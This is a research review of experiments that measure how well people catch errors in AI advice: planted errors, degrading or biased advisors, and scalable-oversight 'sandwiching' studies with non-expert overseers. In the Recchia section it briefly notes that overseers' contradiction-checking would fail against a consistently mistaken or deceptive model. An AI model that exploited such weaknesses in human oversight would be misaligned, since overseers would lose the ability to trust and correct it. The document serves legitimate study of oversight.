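In the coin-flip trial both options were defensible, so the analysts had no errors to catch. When a question has a right answer, experimenters can make the advisor wrong on purpose and count how often people follow the bad advice. They have planted errors in good advice, let a good advisor get steadily worse, used an advisor that was almost always wrong, and given people a poor advisor without telling them it was poor. Each method produces many more wrong answers to study than a good system would. But people respond to how often an advisor is wrong, so making the advisor worse can change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure.

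### Errors planted in good advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included training in evaluating a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the experimenters deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

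Physicians scored 84.9% on average with the error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14.0 after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was probably about twice as large on the cases with flawed recommendations, because the other three cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group given flawed recommendations scored about 62% on the rest. Some physicians in that group never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

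Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed recommendations degraded performance by inducing automation bias. The trial cannot establish this, because no group worked without the AI. Even a physician who recognised every planted error and ignored the advice in those cases would score lower than a colleague who received good advice, because the good advice would improve the colleague's score.

The gap between good and bad advice therefore has two parts. If people score *g* with good advice, *b* with bad advice and *u* alone,

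*g* − *b* = (*g* − *u*) + (*u* − *b*)

The first part is the help people lost because the advice was not good, and the second is the harm the bad advice added. Only the second shows that people gave up correct answers they would have reached alone, and calculating it requires *u*.

An earlier trial suggests that much of the gap could come from losing the help of good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only. If the physicians in the planted-error trial would also have scored about 43% alone, even the flawed advice helped them. That is possible, because a recommendation with a serious error may still suggest a useful test or a second diagnosis worth considering. But the physicians in the planted-error trial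 did much better with good advice than those in the earlier trial did with the model. They may have had easier cases or been better at diagnosis, in which case they would probably have scored above 43% alone.

### A model trained to be biased

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI as a baseline, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model biased on purpose. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

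The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers trained it to recognise age but presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray it had used, and they highlighted features such as bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

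The table separates lost help from added harm. The planted-error trial lacks an unaided baseline, so the last two rows use invented unaided scores of 50% and 75% to show how much the result depends on that baseline.

| Comparison | Alone | Good advice | Bad advice | Lost help (points) | Added harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, predictions only | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% | 2.9 | 11.3 |
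| Jabbour and colleagues, predictions with heat maps | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed cases, if physicians score 50% alone | 50% | 85% | 62% | 35 | −12 |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed cases, if physicians score 75% alone | 75% | 85% | 62% | 10 | 13 |

Without heat maps, the gap between the standard and the biased model was 14.2 points, and about four-fifths of that gap was harm from the biased model. The clinicians would have done better ignoring it. This is much stronger evidence of over-reliance than a gap between good and bad advice would be on its own.

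On the same figures, clinicians gain 2.9 points on ordinary cases and lose 11.3 on biased ones, so the model's benefit would be cancelled out if about 20% of cases were biased (2.9/14.2). With heat maps, the break-even point is about 33% (4.4/13.5). Both estimates assume that clinicians would react to each prediction in the same way if biased ones were rarer or more common.

The heat maps gave clinicians a way to discover that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image. They raised accuracy with the biased model by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but not with the heat maps undoing all of the harm. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that a clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. Someone who does not know that the model should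 rely on the lungs, or who reads a bright patch as a sign of disease, cannot use the map to check the model.

Neither trial gives a direct estimate of *r*. The physicians in Pakistan could leave the advice unread, and a model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 is sometimes right. To calculate *r*, an experimenter needs to know which individual predictions were wrong and what each clinician did with them.

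### An AI that failed in stages

A planted error tests whether overseers notice one bad answer, but in practice they may also have to notice when a working system breaks down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that they believed had been 96% accurate in validation. The experimenters had edited its recommendations so that they were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

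Participants got 81.5% right in the first block and 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so *r* is also 58.3%. If participants had accepted every recommendation in that block, they would have scored zero. They did not accept everything in the first block either. The AI was right 90% of the time in that block, so to score 81.5% they must have rejected at least 9% of its right recommendations.

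After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the experimenters asked directly about changes. This matters for interpreting the last block, where the questions had two options and the AI was always wrong. Anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to make overseers more likely to notice when the AI was wrong, because they would already have formed an opinion.

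In the last block, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up with 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The change across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.037), but the gap in the last block is only about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of significance on its own. It is therefore safer to conclude that answering first gave no protection than that it made people worse.

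The first answers also provide an unaided baseline. Their accuracy did not decline over the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings cannot explain why the final answers got worse. In each of the last three blocks, the final answers were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the first answers.

The third block is the most useful for measuring error detection, because the AI was right half the time. Accuracy in that block equals (1 + *J*)/2, so a score below unaided accuracy *q* means *J* was below the own-knowledge floor of 2*q* − 1. Participants could replay each recording as often as they wanted, but they still did worse than if they had ignored the AI, because any errors they caught by listening again did not make up for the right answers they abandoned.

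The last block also differed from the others in the images the AI displayed of each sound. In this block, the images came from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. Schlicker and colleagues cannot say whether the mismatched images or the wrong recommendations contributed more to the results. The mismatch probably did not make the sounds much harder to classify, though, because people also saw the mismatched images when giving their first answers, and those answers stayed about as accurate as before.

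### An advisor that is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an advisor that was wrong from the start. In five experiments, 3,132 people online were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and could always decline to answer. The experimenters chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model advising people would make something up. In the first experiment, people could send each question to the model. In the next three, they could ask to see an answer it had given earlier, and in the last, such an answer appeared automatically.

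When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% with it. In the three experiments that measured accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

The advice was occasionally right. The experimenters had stored three answers to each question and showed one at random. One of the answers about the colour of a cartoon turtle was "green", which they counted as acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would have been right about 6% of the time, or slightly more if a white football shirt with blue trim also earned credit. In the last experiment, people with the AI and no money at stake were right 7.2% of the time, close to what complete copying would produce.

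People were more careful when money was at stake. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. These participants asked for the AI's answer less often when they had a choice. In the last experiment, payment doubled the share of right answers with the AI to 14% and raised the share of declined questions from 1% to 7%. People without the AI still did far better, getting 27% right and declining 39%. Under the payment rule, the average participant lost about 39 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 4 cents without it.

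Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice was not sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This describes the outcome better than the participants' reasoning, since they did not know that the experimenters had chosen questions the model would get wrong. The hardest question was the only one that three leading models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed, and they often answered the others correctly. Someone with no idea of the answer could reasonably have expected an AI to know it.

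The loss of right answers is harder to defend. If people had consulted the AI only on questions they couldn't answer themselves, they would have got at least as many right as the group without it. Their accuracy was 18 percentage points lower, so some of them gave up answers they knew or could have remembered.

These experiments measure deference well, but they cannot show whether people detect errors, because most people could not check the advice. Someone who has never seen the film has no reason to find "a boar", the wrong answer, less plausible than "a griffin", the right one. Such a person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so *h* = 1 − *r* and *J* is zero, whatever their attitude to AI. A trusting person might have an *r* of 0.05 and a suspicious one 0.95, but neither has detected an error. The suspicious person would still look like an excellent overseer because, as in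 the experiment on teachers' grading, there was almost no right advice on which to measure *h*.

People in these experiments could have rejected the advice because they remembered the film, distrusted AI in general, or looked up the answer elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up.

Two changes would turn the design into a test of error detection. First, half of the stored answers would have to be right, chosen at random for each participant, which would provide *h*. Second, some participants would have the option of watching a short clip of the relevant scene. If *J* is higher in the group with clips, people may be using them to catch errors, or they may be answering from the clip without reading the advice. A third group with clips but no AI would help separate these explanations. The medical experiments came closer to this design, since clinicians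 had X-rays, laboratory results or recordings to compare with the AI's answer.

### Poor advisors that people expected to be good

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when people do not know that an advisor is poor. Participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person, and guessed which contestant was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch. Depending on the group, the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only some participants learned how accurate the AI was.

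The worst advisor was right only 20% of the time. Participants who did not know this relied on it so much that their final guesses were less accurate than their first ones. Participants who knew relied on it less, and their accuracy did not fall. The best advisor improved participants' guesses whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how good they expected the AI to be, and attribute the over-reliance on poor advisors to overly high expectations.

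GPT-4 guessed on 132 transcripts, getting 74 right and 58 wrong, and each of the three advisors was built from a different mix of the two groups. The worst advisor therefore came with transcripts that were mostly hard for GPT-4. These were also hard for people, whose own first guesses on them were worse than chance. Comparing final accuracy across the advisors would mix the quality of the advice with the difficulty of the transcripts. Comparing people who knew the advisor's accuracy with people who did not avoids this problem, because both groups read the same transcripts.

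Telling people that an advisor is poor does not necessarily make them better at spotting its errors. If they accept right and wrong guesses at the same rate, and lower both rates equally once told, *J* stays at zero, though their accuracy can improve because most of the guesses are wrong.

A poor advisor may also help. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that people made better forecasts with an AI assistant even when the researchers had deliberately biased it. Simple averaging could produce this result, so it doesn't show that the forecasters saw through the bias and used only the good parts of the advice.

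Suppose people move a fraction *w* of the way from their own estimate to the advice. Let *H* be the average squared error of their own estimates and *A* that of the advice. If the two sets of errors are independent and people's own errors average zero, the squared error of the final estimates is on average

(1 − *w*)²*H* + *w*²*A*

This is lower than *H* whenever *A*/*H* is below (2 − *w*)/*w*, which is about 4.1 at the average weight of 0.39 from the judge-advisor experiments. An assistant whose squared error is four times people's own could therefore still improve their estimates slightly, even if they gave every piece of its advice the same weight and never looked for errors.

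A degraded advisor can therefore still provide useful information. An experimenter who wants to subtract the effect of having any assistant at all needs a sham that adds no information, like the aneurysm software that found almost nothing.

### How overseers learn an advisor's reliability

Overseers who think errors are common will probably look harder for them. Suppose an overseer checks some answers and accepts the rest unread, and that checking catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. With the real system, which is right 90% of the time, the overseer checks one answer in five, so *r* is 0.16. With a degraded version that is right half the time, the same overseer notices the errors and checks seven answers in ten, so *r* rises to 0.56. The experimenter would report that oversight catches more than half of the system's errors, when in ordinary use it catches about one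 in six.

Whether people change in this way depends on how quickly they learn the advisor's reliability. If nobody tells them the right answers, their main clue is how often the AI disagrees with them. On two-option questions, if the AI is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent,

rate of disagreement = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *q* − *p*(2*q* − 1)

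The own-knowledge floor, 2*q* − 1, also determines how much the rate of disagreement changes when the AI gets worse. The table applies the formula to the reliabilities in the heart-sound experiment, with three invented levels of skill.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10, person right 75% of the time alone | Disagreements in 10, person right 60% alone | Disagreements in 10, person right 50% alone |
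|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A person who can only guess will disagree with the AI half the time however accurate the AI is, and so can never learn its reliability from disagreement. People therefore need a way to check the AI's answers to learn how reliable it is, as well as to catch individual errors. Even a person who is right 75% of the time would disagree with the AI in only 4.5 cases out of ten when its accuracy is 60%, compared with 3.0 when it is 90%, and that difference could easily be due to chance. People and AI systems also tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, which makes disagreement an even weaker sign of the AI's reliability.

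A total failure should be easier to notice, because disagreements would rise to 7.5 in ten. But a disagreement does not show who is wrong. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and many of them had little clinical experience. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own first answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, and suggest that they questioned their own judgement instead of the system. This would explain why answering first did not protect them, since it made the disagreements more obvious but they drew the wrong conclusion.

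Experimenters can control what people have learned about an advisor by choosing the first few trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

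| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings, suggestion right (*h*) | Right ratings, suggestion wrong | Lowest possible *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.01 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |

The last column is the sum of the two percentages, expressed as proportions, minus 1. This is the lowest possible *J*, because the rating scale has more than two categories and some of the wrong ratings may not have followed the suggestion. Experience helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit came from examining the suggestions and how much from already knowing the answers.

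Starting with right answers leads overseers to trust the system, as most users of a good system would. That trust may not last, because each radiologist had seen 12 wrong suggestions by the end of the session, and those who noticed the first few may have treated the later ones differently.

One solution is to analyse only the first error. After ten right answers, the experimenter randomly gives each person either a right or a wrong answer to the eleventh question. Everyone has had the same experience up to that point, so *h* and *r* on this question describe how people treat an advisor that had been right every time before. However, each person contributes only one answer, so measuring *J* with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 245 people if they accepted 94% of right answers and rejected half of the wrong ones.

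Telling people the advisor's accuracy gives them less to learn, but it is not obvious which accuracy they should hear. If they hear the real system's accuracy while using a degraded version, the experimenter has misled them, and deferring to the advisor is partly a reasonable response to false information. Collins made this objection to an earlier experiment on anchoring, and it also applies to the 96% figure in the heart-sound experiment. The deception in the heart-sound experiment had a purpose, because hospitals will have read good validation results for systems that later break down. If people hear the degraded version's true accuracy instead, they will treat it as a bad advisor, and the results will be weak evidence of how they treat the real one.

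Stated accuracy also tends to come with other help, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) repeated the design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. One group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light summarising how three other language models rated the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately. Only the traffic light could help physicians tell a flawed recommendation from a good one, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. However, a physician who simply distrusts every recommendation with a red light is deferring to the three other models and may not have found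 any errors independently.

Experimenters can also keep the error rate fixed throughout the experiment. If *h* and *r* are the same in the first and last quarters, people have probably not adjusted to the degraded advisor. If they change, the early trials are a better guide to the real system. Schlicker and colleagues could not make this comparison, because every participant got the four reliability levels in the same order. They would have needed another group whose AI stayed at 90% for all 40 sounds. Any change in that group would come from practice, tiredness or familiarity, and they could subtract it from the change in the group with the failing AI.

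Experimenters can also compare advisors with different fixed error rates. People might reject 50% of wrong answers from an advisor that is wrong half the time, 35% when it is wrong a quarter of the time, and 25% when it is wrong a tenth of the time. In that case, the 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often people would reject a good system's wrong answers. If people reject about 50% at all three error rates, the degraded advisor is an adequate substitute for a good one.

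An experimenter with enough money can avoid the substitution by keeping the error rate realistic and recruiting more people. An advisor that is wrong 10% of the time gives each person only four wrong answers in 40 questions, but 200 people would see 800 in total. That is enough to estimate *r* to within a few percentage points, provided the experimenter still randomizes which questions get wrong answers.

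## Sandwiching experiments and the score of an overseer who always defers

Experimenters who plant errors in an AI's advice must know the right answers. Some AI safety researchers are more concerned with future systems that know more than anyone overseeing them, because nobody could score those overseers' answers. They call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Since 2021 they have had a way to study it with existing models.

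### Overseers who know less than the model

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) used the name "sandwiching" for experiments in which a model does a task better than one group of people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, and the experts then judge the result. Cotra's examples include people who can't program overseeing a model that writes code, and people who barely know French overseeing a model that translates into it.

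The experts must not help the overseers. In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed with a reader that the experts must be entirely absent from the training process. The same reader doubted that the problem had a good solution in practice, comparing it to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. The owner depends on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. Even after centuries of practice with this arrangement, an owner who also knows the law would usually get a better contract.

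Sandwiching works only while some people are still better than the model. Cotra starts by assuming that techniques that work in sandwiching experiments have a good chance of continuing to work when no one is better than the model. Whether they do depends on why they worked. If overseers succeeded because they knew things that the model did not, their success would disappear as the model learned those things.

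### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used four-option questions from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant built by Anthropic.

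Five people worked on each test. They answered 100 questions while chatting with the assistant in any way they liked, then another 100 alone. Published test answers took the place of the experts.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
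| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone, and much higher than people alone. Bowman and colleagues called this an encouraging sign but did not claim that chatting would be enough to oversee more capable systems. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims. On MMLU, the assistant raised people's confidence by 26 points but their accuracy by only 18.

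The averages leave out the best person in each group, who scored 84% or 89% alone. Including them would have broken the assumption that overseers know less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes failures of assistance harder to see. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not, but they don't seem to have learned much from it. Their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

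Participants said they checked the assistant by asking for individual facts before revealing the question, presenting each option separately as a true-or-false claim, and resetting the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they also asked for quotations that they could look up in the story. If these checks produced the gain, the experiment is good evidence that participants detected the assistant's errors.

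### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

Recchia and colleagues suspect that on MMLU people mostly answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gain. Suppose people know a share *k* of the answers and guess among four options otherwise. Their unaided score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and a score of 57.2% implies that *k* is 0.43. If they copy the model on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they score

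0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The actual score was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because people can't always tell which answers they know, and the model was probably less accurate on questions that people also found hard. But people who asked the model to reason carefully may have got better answers from it. With the model's best score of 65.6%, the strategy would give 80%.

Recchia and colleagues also found in the transcripts that people who answered MMLU questions correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

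This fits the simple strategy, but it does not show that questioning the model was useless. People probably asked more about hard questions, and would have got more of those wrong anyway. Only an experiment that randomly limited the number of messages could separate the two effects. But people also gave many right answers without sending any messages, which shows that their own knowledge contributed to the team's score.

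On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues think the simple strategy would not have helped there because nobody had time to read the story. Checking quotations may have mattered more.

### Study 1: four questions, one of them wrong

Recchia and colleagues then tested overseers on topics they would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. An overseer who always adopted the model's direct answer, which the researchers call its "guess", would therefore score 75%.

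Participants first answered each question alone and stated how likely they thought each option was. They then chatted with GPT-3.5, without looking anything up elsewhere, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the checking techniques from the earlier experiment. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

Their accuracy rose 16 points, from the 55% that people scored working alone to 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). Copying the model's guess would have scored 75%, and the 4-point difference was statistically significant.

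Before the chat, half of the participants also read an argument from the model for each option. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The planned analysis found no overall benefit from the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were more often right on the questions the model got wrong, where an overseer is most needed.

Yet the people who had not read the arguments gave more accurate probabilities overall, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to deference, since these participants trusted the model more and it was right three-quarters of the time. A good Brier score, like good accuracy, therefore does not show that people are catching errors.

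### Estimating error detection in Study 1

Recchia and colleagues do not report *h*, *r* or *J*, but their figures allow an estimate of all three.

The 192 people gave 768 answers in total. The model's guess was wrong for 192 of these, and participants overrode it in 72 cases, so *r* is 72/192, or about 0.38. An overall accuracy of 0.71 means about 545 right answers. Subtracting the 72 leaves 473 right answers on the 576 questions where the guess was right, so *h* is about 0.82. Therefore

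*J* = 0.82 + 0.38 − 1 = 0.20

The own-knowledge floor, 2*q* − 1, is 0.10 when unaided accuracy, *q*, is 0.55. If the same people kept the same habits with an advisor that was right half the time, their accuracy would be (1 + 0.20)/2, or 0.60.

| Overseer | *h* | *r* | *J* | Accuracy in Study 1 | Accuracy, advisor right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopts the model's guess | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 50% |
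| Ignores the model | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 55% | 55% |
| Participants, on average | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 71% | 60% |

When the model was usually right, participants did worse than they would have by always deferring to it, but with a random advisor they would do better than always deferring. They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and about half of that ability could have come from what they already knew.

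Even with this ability, the participants lost points by departing from the model's guess. They did so about 175 times, moving to the right answer 72 times (41%) and to the wrong one about 103 times. Had they chosen cases at random, they would have been right 25% of the time, because the guess was wrong in a quarter of cases. But departing from the guess raises the score only if the new answer is right more than half the time.

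The value of *r* also suggests that the model misled people. Where the model's guess was wrong, they got only 38% of the questions right, compared with 55% of all questions when they worked alone. If those questions were no harder for people than the rest, people would have got about 34 more of them right without the model. They gained far more than that on the other questions by consulting it.

These estimates depend on several approximations:

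- The unaided accuracy of 55% is an average over all questions. If people alone got 45% right where the model was wrong and 58% where it was right, the floor would be 0.03 instead of 0.10.
- Anyone who gave both options a probability of exactly 50% counts as wrong. This makes unaided accuracy look lower than it would if such answers earned half a point, so the true floor may be higher.
- *J* exceeds the floor by about 0.10, which is slightly less than twice the standard error if all answers are independent. The real difference could be close to zero.
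- The figures combine people who read the two arguments with people who did not.
- People would probably change their habits if they noticed that an advisor was wrong half the time.

### How people came to reject wrong answers

The guess is also an imperfect record of the advice, because the researchers obtained it before the experiment and GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a different answer in conversation. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that preceded a successful override and found several explanations.

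| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The person found contradictions in the model's claims, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the conversation | 20 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person apparently gave the opposite answer to the one they intended | 4 |
| The person consulted an outside source, against the rules | 1 |
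| The person already knew the answer | 1 |

Only the 40 conversations in the first row, 21% of the 192 wrong guesses, involved successful probing. Some of these successes may have been luck, since a person who stops trusting the model and picks an option at random will be right half the time.

In the 20 cases where the model supported the right answer, people did not have to reject anything it told them. Excluding them reduces *r* to 52/172, or 0.30, and *J* to 0.12, barely above the floor. However, the model presumably also switched from right guesses to wrong answers in some conversations. People who followed it there count as having rejected good advice, which makes *h* too low. Recchia and colleagues classified only the successful overrides, so the net effect of these switches on *J* is unclear.

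Finding contradictions helped because GPT-3.5 often contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that this would not help with a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

Recchia and colleagues' attempt to automate good questioning gives another reason for caution. They had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning it on 72 new questions, of which it normally got 75% right. Half of the participants knew that they would earn £6 if imitating their method raised the model's accuracy by ten points, but this had no significant effect on their answers. Nobody's method reached the target. The best one raised accuracy to 84.9% and came from a participant whose conversations had been unusually long. Recchia and colleagues suspect that these conversations mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider. If so, the participant improved the answers without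 being especially good at judging them.

### Study 2: twenty minutes of research per question

Participants in Study 1 had little time and could not check the model's claims elsewhere. Study 2 removed both limits. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The question topics were similar to Study 1's, except that surgery replaced medicine. For each question, participants stated a first opinion, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, stated their opinion again, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They could not use other AI systems. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so the deference baseline was again 75%.

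A randomly chosen half also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. For example, one Lojban question asked for the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and GPT-4's suggestions included looking up whether two of the words meant "cry" and "scream".

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always adopting GPT-4's answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 74% |
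| GPT-4's answer, then research with suggested questions | 73% |
| Research without any AI | 73% |

The suggested questions gave no measurable benefit. In the first of the experiment's two waves, people who received them did slightly worse. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The last row comes from only ten people, whom Recchia and colleagues recruited separately. Their scores ranged widely, and the average for such people could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

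Similar totals can hide very different ways of using the AI. All three of these invented overseers would score 74% with GPT-4:

| Share of right answers accepted (*h*) | Share of wrong answers rejected (*r*) | *J* | Accuracy, advisor right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 74% |

The spread of scores suggests that participants were closer to the first overseer than to the last. If equally able people each had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 by chance alone. Among the people who researched without the suggested questions, the standard deviation was only 0.04. If everyone deferred completely, they would all score 36 out of 48, and the standard deviation would be zero. This evidence is indirect, because differences in difficulty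 between questions also narrow the spread. In the ten-person group, the standard deviation was 0.12.

That group also provides an estimate of the own-knowledge floor, or more exactly of what people can find out without AI. At 73% accuracy, the floor is 0.46. An overseer who scores 74% with GPT-4 can reach this floor only by accepting at most 75% of its right answers. The narrow spread suggests that participants accepted more than that. If so, they rejected too few of the wrong answers to reach the floor, and GPT-4's answers would have replaced some of what people could have found through their own research, though ten people are too few to be sure.

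### More confidence in wrong answers

In Study 2, people who spent 20 minutes researching a wrong answer became more confident in it on average, whether or not they had the suggested questions. The research should have made them less confident. Their confidence in right answers rose by more, so they showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants believed from the start that GPT-4 was probably right. When they found nothing that specifically contradicted its answer, many took this as confirmation. One participant wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

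An overseer can reasonably become more confident in an answer after finding no contradiction. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the overseer finds an apparent contradiction when researching 15 of the 75 right answers and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the 70 answers without a contradiction, 60 are right, so the overseer's confidence in these should rise from 75% to about 86%. Confidence in the other 30 should fall to 50%, because only 15 of them are right.

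But wrong answers produce contradictions more often, so in this example average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 64%. More generally, people who start with a sensible level of trust, and know how likely each finding is for right and for wrong answers, should become less confident in wrong answers on average. Participants apparently treated the lack of a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was.

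There are other possible causes besides confirmation bias. GPT-4 answered these 12 questions wrong, and the information that was easiest to find online may have led people to the same wrong answers. Participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first, then moved closer to the 75% that its accuracy justified. If the ten people who worked without AI also became more confident in the wrong options on those 12 questions as they did their research, the sources would be a likelier cause than GPT-4's answers.

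In the second wave, participants still became more confident in wrong answers after research, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer across 45 questions.

### Whether better protocols would do better

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested simple protocols with non-expert overseers on two-option questions. Many of the suggested questions were poor, and participants may have varied in how hard they tried. Better help or more knowledgeable overseers might have produced different results.

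Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also argue that existing experiments, particularly those on debate between AI systems, do not generalise to other protocols. This limits what can be concluded from a method's success as much as from its failure.

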